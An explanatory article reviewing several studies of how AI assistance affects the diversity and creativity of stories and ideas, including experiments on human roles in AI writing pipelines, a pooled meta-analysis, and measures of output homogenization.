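In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (October 2026), Li, Hu and colleagues asked where a person could best contribute to a story written mostly by AI. Each story went through six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo did each step. The researchers measured a story's diversity as 1 minus its average similarity to other stories from the same prompt.

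Stories written entirely by AI were rated more creative than stories written entirely by people (5.10 vs. 4.35 out of 7), but they were less diverse (0.19 vs. 0.53). Two of the AI stories had the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter. The AI stories were written by GPT-4 Turbo, which was an old model by 2026, and newer models might have produced a different gap.

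Giving people one of the four roles led to these levels of diversity in the final stories:

| What people did | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Revised the story | 0.401 |
| Planned it | 0.358 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.278 |
| Reviewed it | 0.214 |

(One sentence in the paper assigns the 0.401 to reviewing, but the other results show that it belongs to revising.)

Reviewing made little difference because the AI could ignore the advice. Drafts by people were at first about as diverse as AI drafts based on people's plans, but two rounds of AI revision removed more variety from the people's drafts. Revisers had two turns, including the last, so nothing could undo their changes, but their stories also had the lowest average creativity rating, 4.54.

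Li and colleagues recommend having people do the planning because it increased diversity without a detectable loss of creativity. But with only about 24 stories per condition, a moderate loss could have gone undetected.

A month later, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of dividing work between people and AI. The tasks were to write very short stories and to propose hypotheses about strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one. Diversity fell most when people copied the AI's answer. When the AI supplied ideas and people did the writing, the stories were slightly less diverse than those by people working alone, but the hypotheses were more diverse. Letting the AI draw on five models and many invented personas increased diversity in most arrangements.

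They also worked out what happens when only some people use AI. If a share x of writers use it, the average distance between two texts is

D(x) = (1 − x)² × D(people) + x² × D(AI users) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between the groups).

Diversity, measured as the average distance between texts, depends on the distances between texts by two people writing alone, by two AI users, and by one of each. Suppose these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Diversity is then 0.5 if nobody uses AI, 0.4 if everyone does, and about 0.53 if a third of writers do. A few AI users can make the whole set more varied because their texts differ from everyone else's, even though those texts resemble one another.

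Several of the measured curves did peak at partial adoption. An experiment that only compares users with non-users would not detect these peaks. But Nguyen and colleagues calculated the curves by mixing texts from separate groups, so they didn't observe how people behave as AI use spreads. For example, writers might start to avoid an idea once they had seen it often.

### An experiment in which AI ideas increased variety

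The main contrary result comes from Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. They had 844 volunteers suggest creative uses for five everyday things, including a tire and a shoe. Each person first saw six examples, which all came from people in the control condition. In the other conditions, some came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so.

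The human examples were the latest answers from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas could spread from person to person. After every 20 answers, the chain restarted with new examples.

The researchers measured diversity as the median distance between the embeddings of all pairs of answers in a condition. Diversity was higher when people saw many AI ideas than in the control condition, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't. A delta of 0.31 means that a random value from the condition with many labeled AI ideas is higher than one from the control condition about 66% of the time. The average creativity of the answers, as scored by a trained model, did not change.

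The result differs from Doshi and Hauser's largely because of the control condition. Their control writers worked alone, while the control participants in this experiment saw what others had just suggested, and the answers in each chain became more alike as it went on. Ideas from ChatGPT interrupted this convergence. Ideas from people outside the chain might have done so just as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

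The participants also only saw AI ideas, without asking for them or working on them. The two experiments are therefore compatible. AI can make a group's ideas more varied if its members would otherwise copy each other, and less varied if they would otherwise think independently.

### What the pooled evidence adds

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of 28 studies. It expressed each effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. AI assistance raised people's creative performance by 0.27 and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86.

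The second figure is large, but it comes from only six results in four studies. Two of the results are from Doshi and Hauser and share a control group. Another, from Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, compares stories by people with stories by models, so it doesn't test assistance. It appears to be the fourth result, which Holzner and colleagues identify as an outlier. Without that outlier, the estimated loss of diversity falls to 0.66, with a plausible range from 0.40 to 0.91. The pooled estimate also leaves out the diversity result from Ashkinaze and colleagues, who found an increase.

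A loss of diversity therefore seems common when people get AI help individually, but 0.86 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

Moon, Green and Kushlev measured how much new content each additional essay brought to a collection. Essays by people added two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as essays by GPT-4, according to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026). Dhingra notes that the contribution of each new essay also fell faster for GPT-4 than for people as the collection grew.

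How much more people add than a model does depends on the size of the collection. Suppose every essay by a model makes one of ten equally common points, and every essay by a person makes one of 100. The 11th essay makes a new point 35% of the time if a model writes it and 90% of the time if a person does, a ratio of 2.6. By the 51st essay, the figures are 0.5% and 61%, a ratio of more than 100. A claim that people add "eight times as much" is therefore incomplete without the number of essays.

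These essays came from GPT-4 alone, so they show what could happen if people submitted its text unchanged. The experiments with users suggest that editing prevents much of this loss.

### Would readers notice?

None of these experiments showed people a set of assisted texts and a set of unassisted ones and asked which was more varied. This test would be easy to run. Tevet and Berant found that people could recognize a set of sentences that repeated one idea, but the differences between assisted and unassisted stories are much smaller.

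The closest evidence comes from Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. Eleven people looked at 105 pairs of answers by GPT-4o and decided whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different. The researchers compared the majority's decisions with several automatic measures. For creative writing, these were the rank correlations:

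| Measure | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 0.79 |
| Difference in vocabulary | 0.70 |
| Classifier from *NoveltyBench* | 0.66 |
| Compression | 0.19 |

The correlation of 0.79 gives some support to experiments that rely on embeddings. But it is based on only 15 pairs of creative texts, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. People also agreed with each other less often about creative writing than about any other kind of task (74% of the time, compared with 90% overall).

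Some of the answers came from prompts that told GPT-4o to vary the tone, theme or structure, which probably made the differences easier to see. Two stories by different users of the same chatbot may differ in subtler ways. A competition judge who reads 500 entries could easily notice an average similarity that is half a standard deviation higher, but someone who reads only two might not notice it at all.

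### When similarity does no harm

Jain and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of task and argue that researchers should decide which differences matter for a task before they call its results too similar. Answers to a maths problem, for example, should differ in method but reach the same solution. Responses to a creative request should differ in features such as plot, genre and setting, not only in vocabulary.

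One request can also need both sameness and variety. In Dhingra's example, someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts and the warnings about dangerous doses should always be the same, but the answer should offer a range of treatments.

The same reasoning applies to people who write with AI. In Jo and Raghavan's study, everyone who wrote a pitch for a camera got the same specifications, and the bonus for technical quality depended partly on communicating them. If an AI assistant reminds more people to mention the zoom lens, the pitches become more alike and also more useful.

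Even in fiction, a set of stories can lose diversity for good reasons. In Li and colleagues' study, stories written without AI became less diverse during revision, while their average creativity ratings hardly changed. One draft, about a young man asleep on a bench, had little to do with the prompt. The next participant turned the scene into an AI's first moments of consciousness, which brought the story closer to the prompt, and its creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Some of the variety in unassisted writing comes from misunderstood instructions and abandoned plots, and readers may prefer stories without it.

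Whether the remaining loss matters depends on whether the same person reads many of the stories. A parent who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story needs one their child will enjoy, and it makes no difference to the child if a thousand other families hear about the same sea monster. The similarity is a problem for a magazine editor who receives a thousand stories about that monster, even if each is better than what its author would have written alone.
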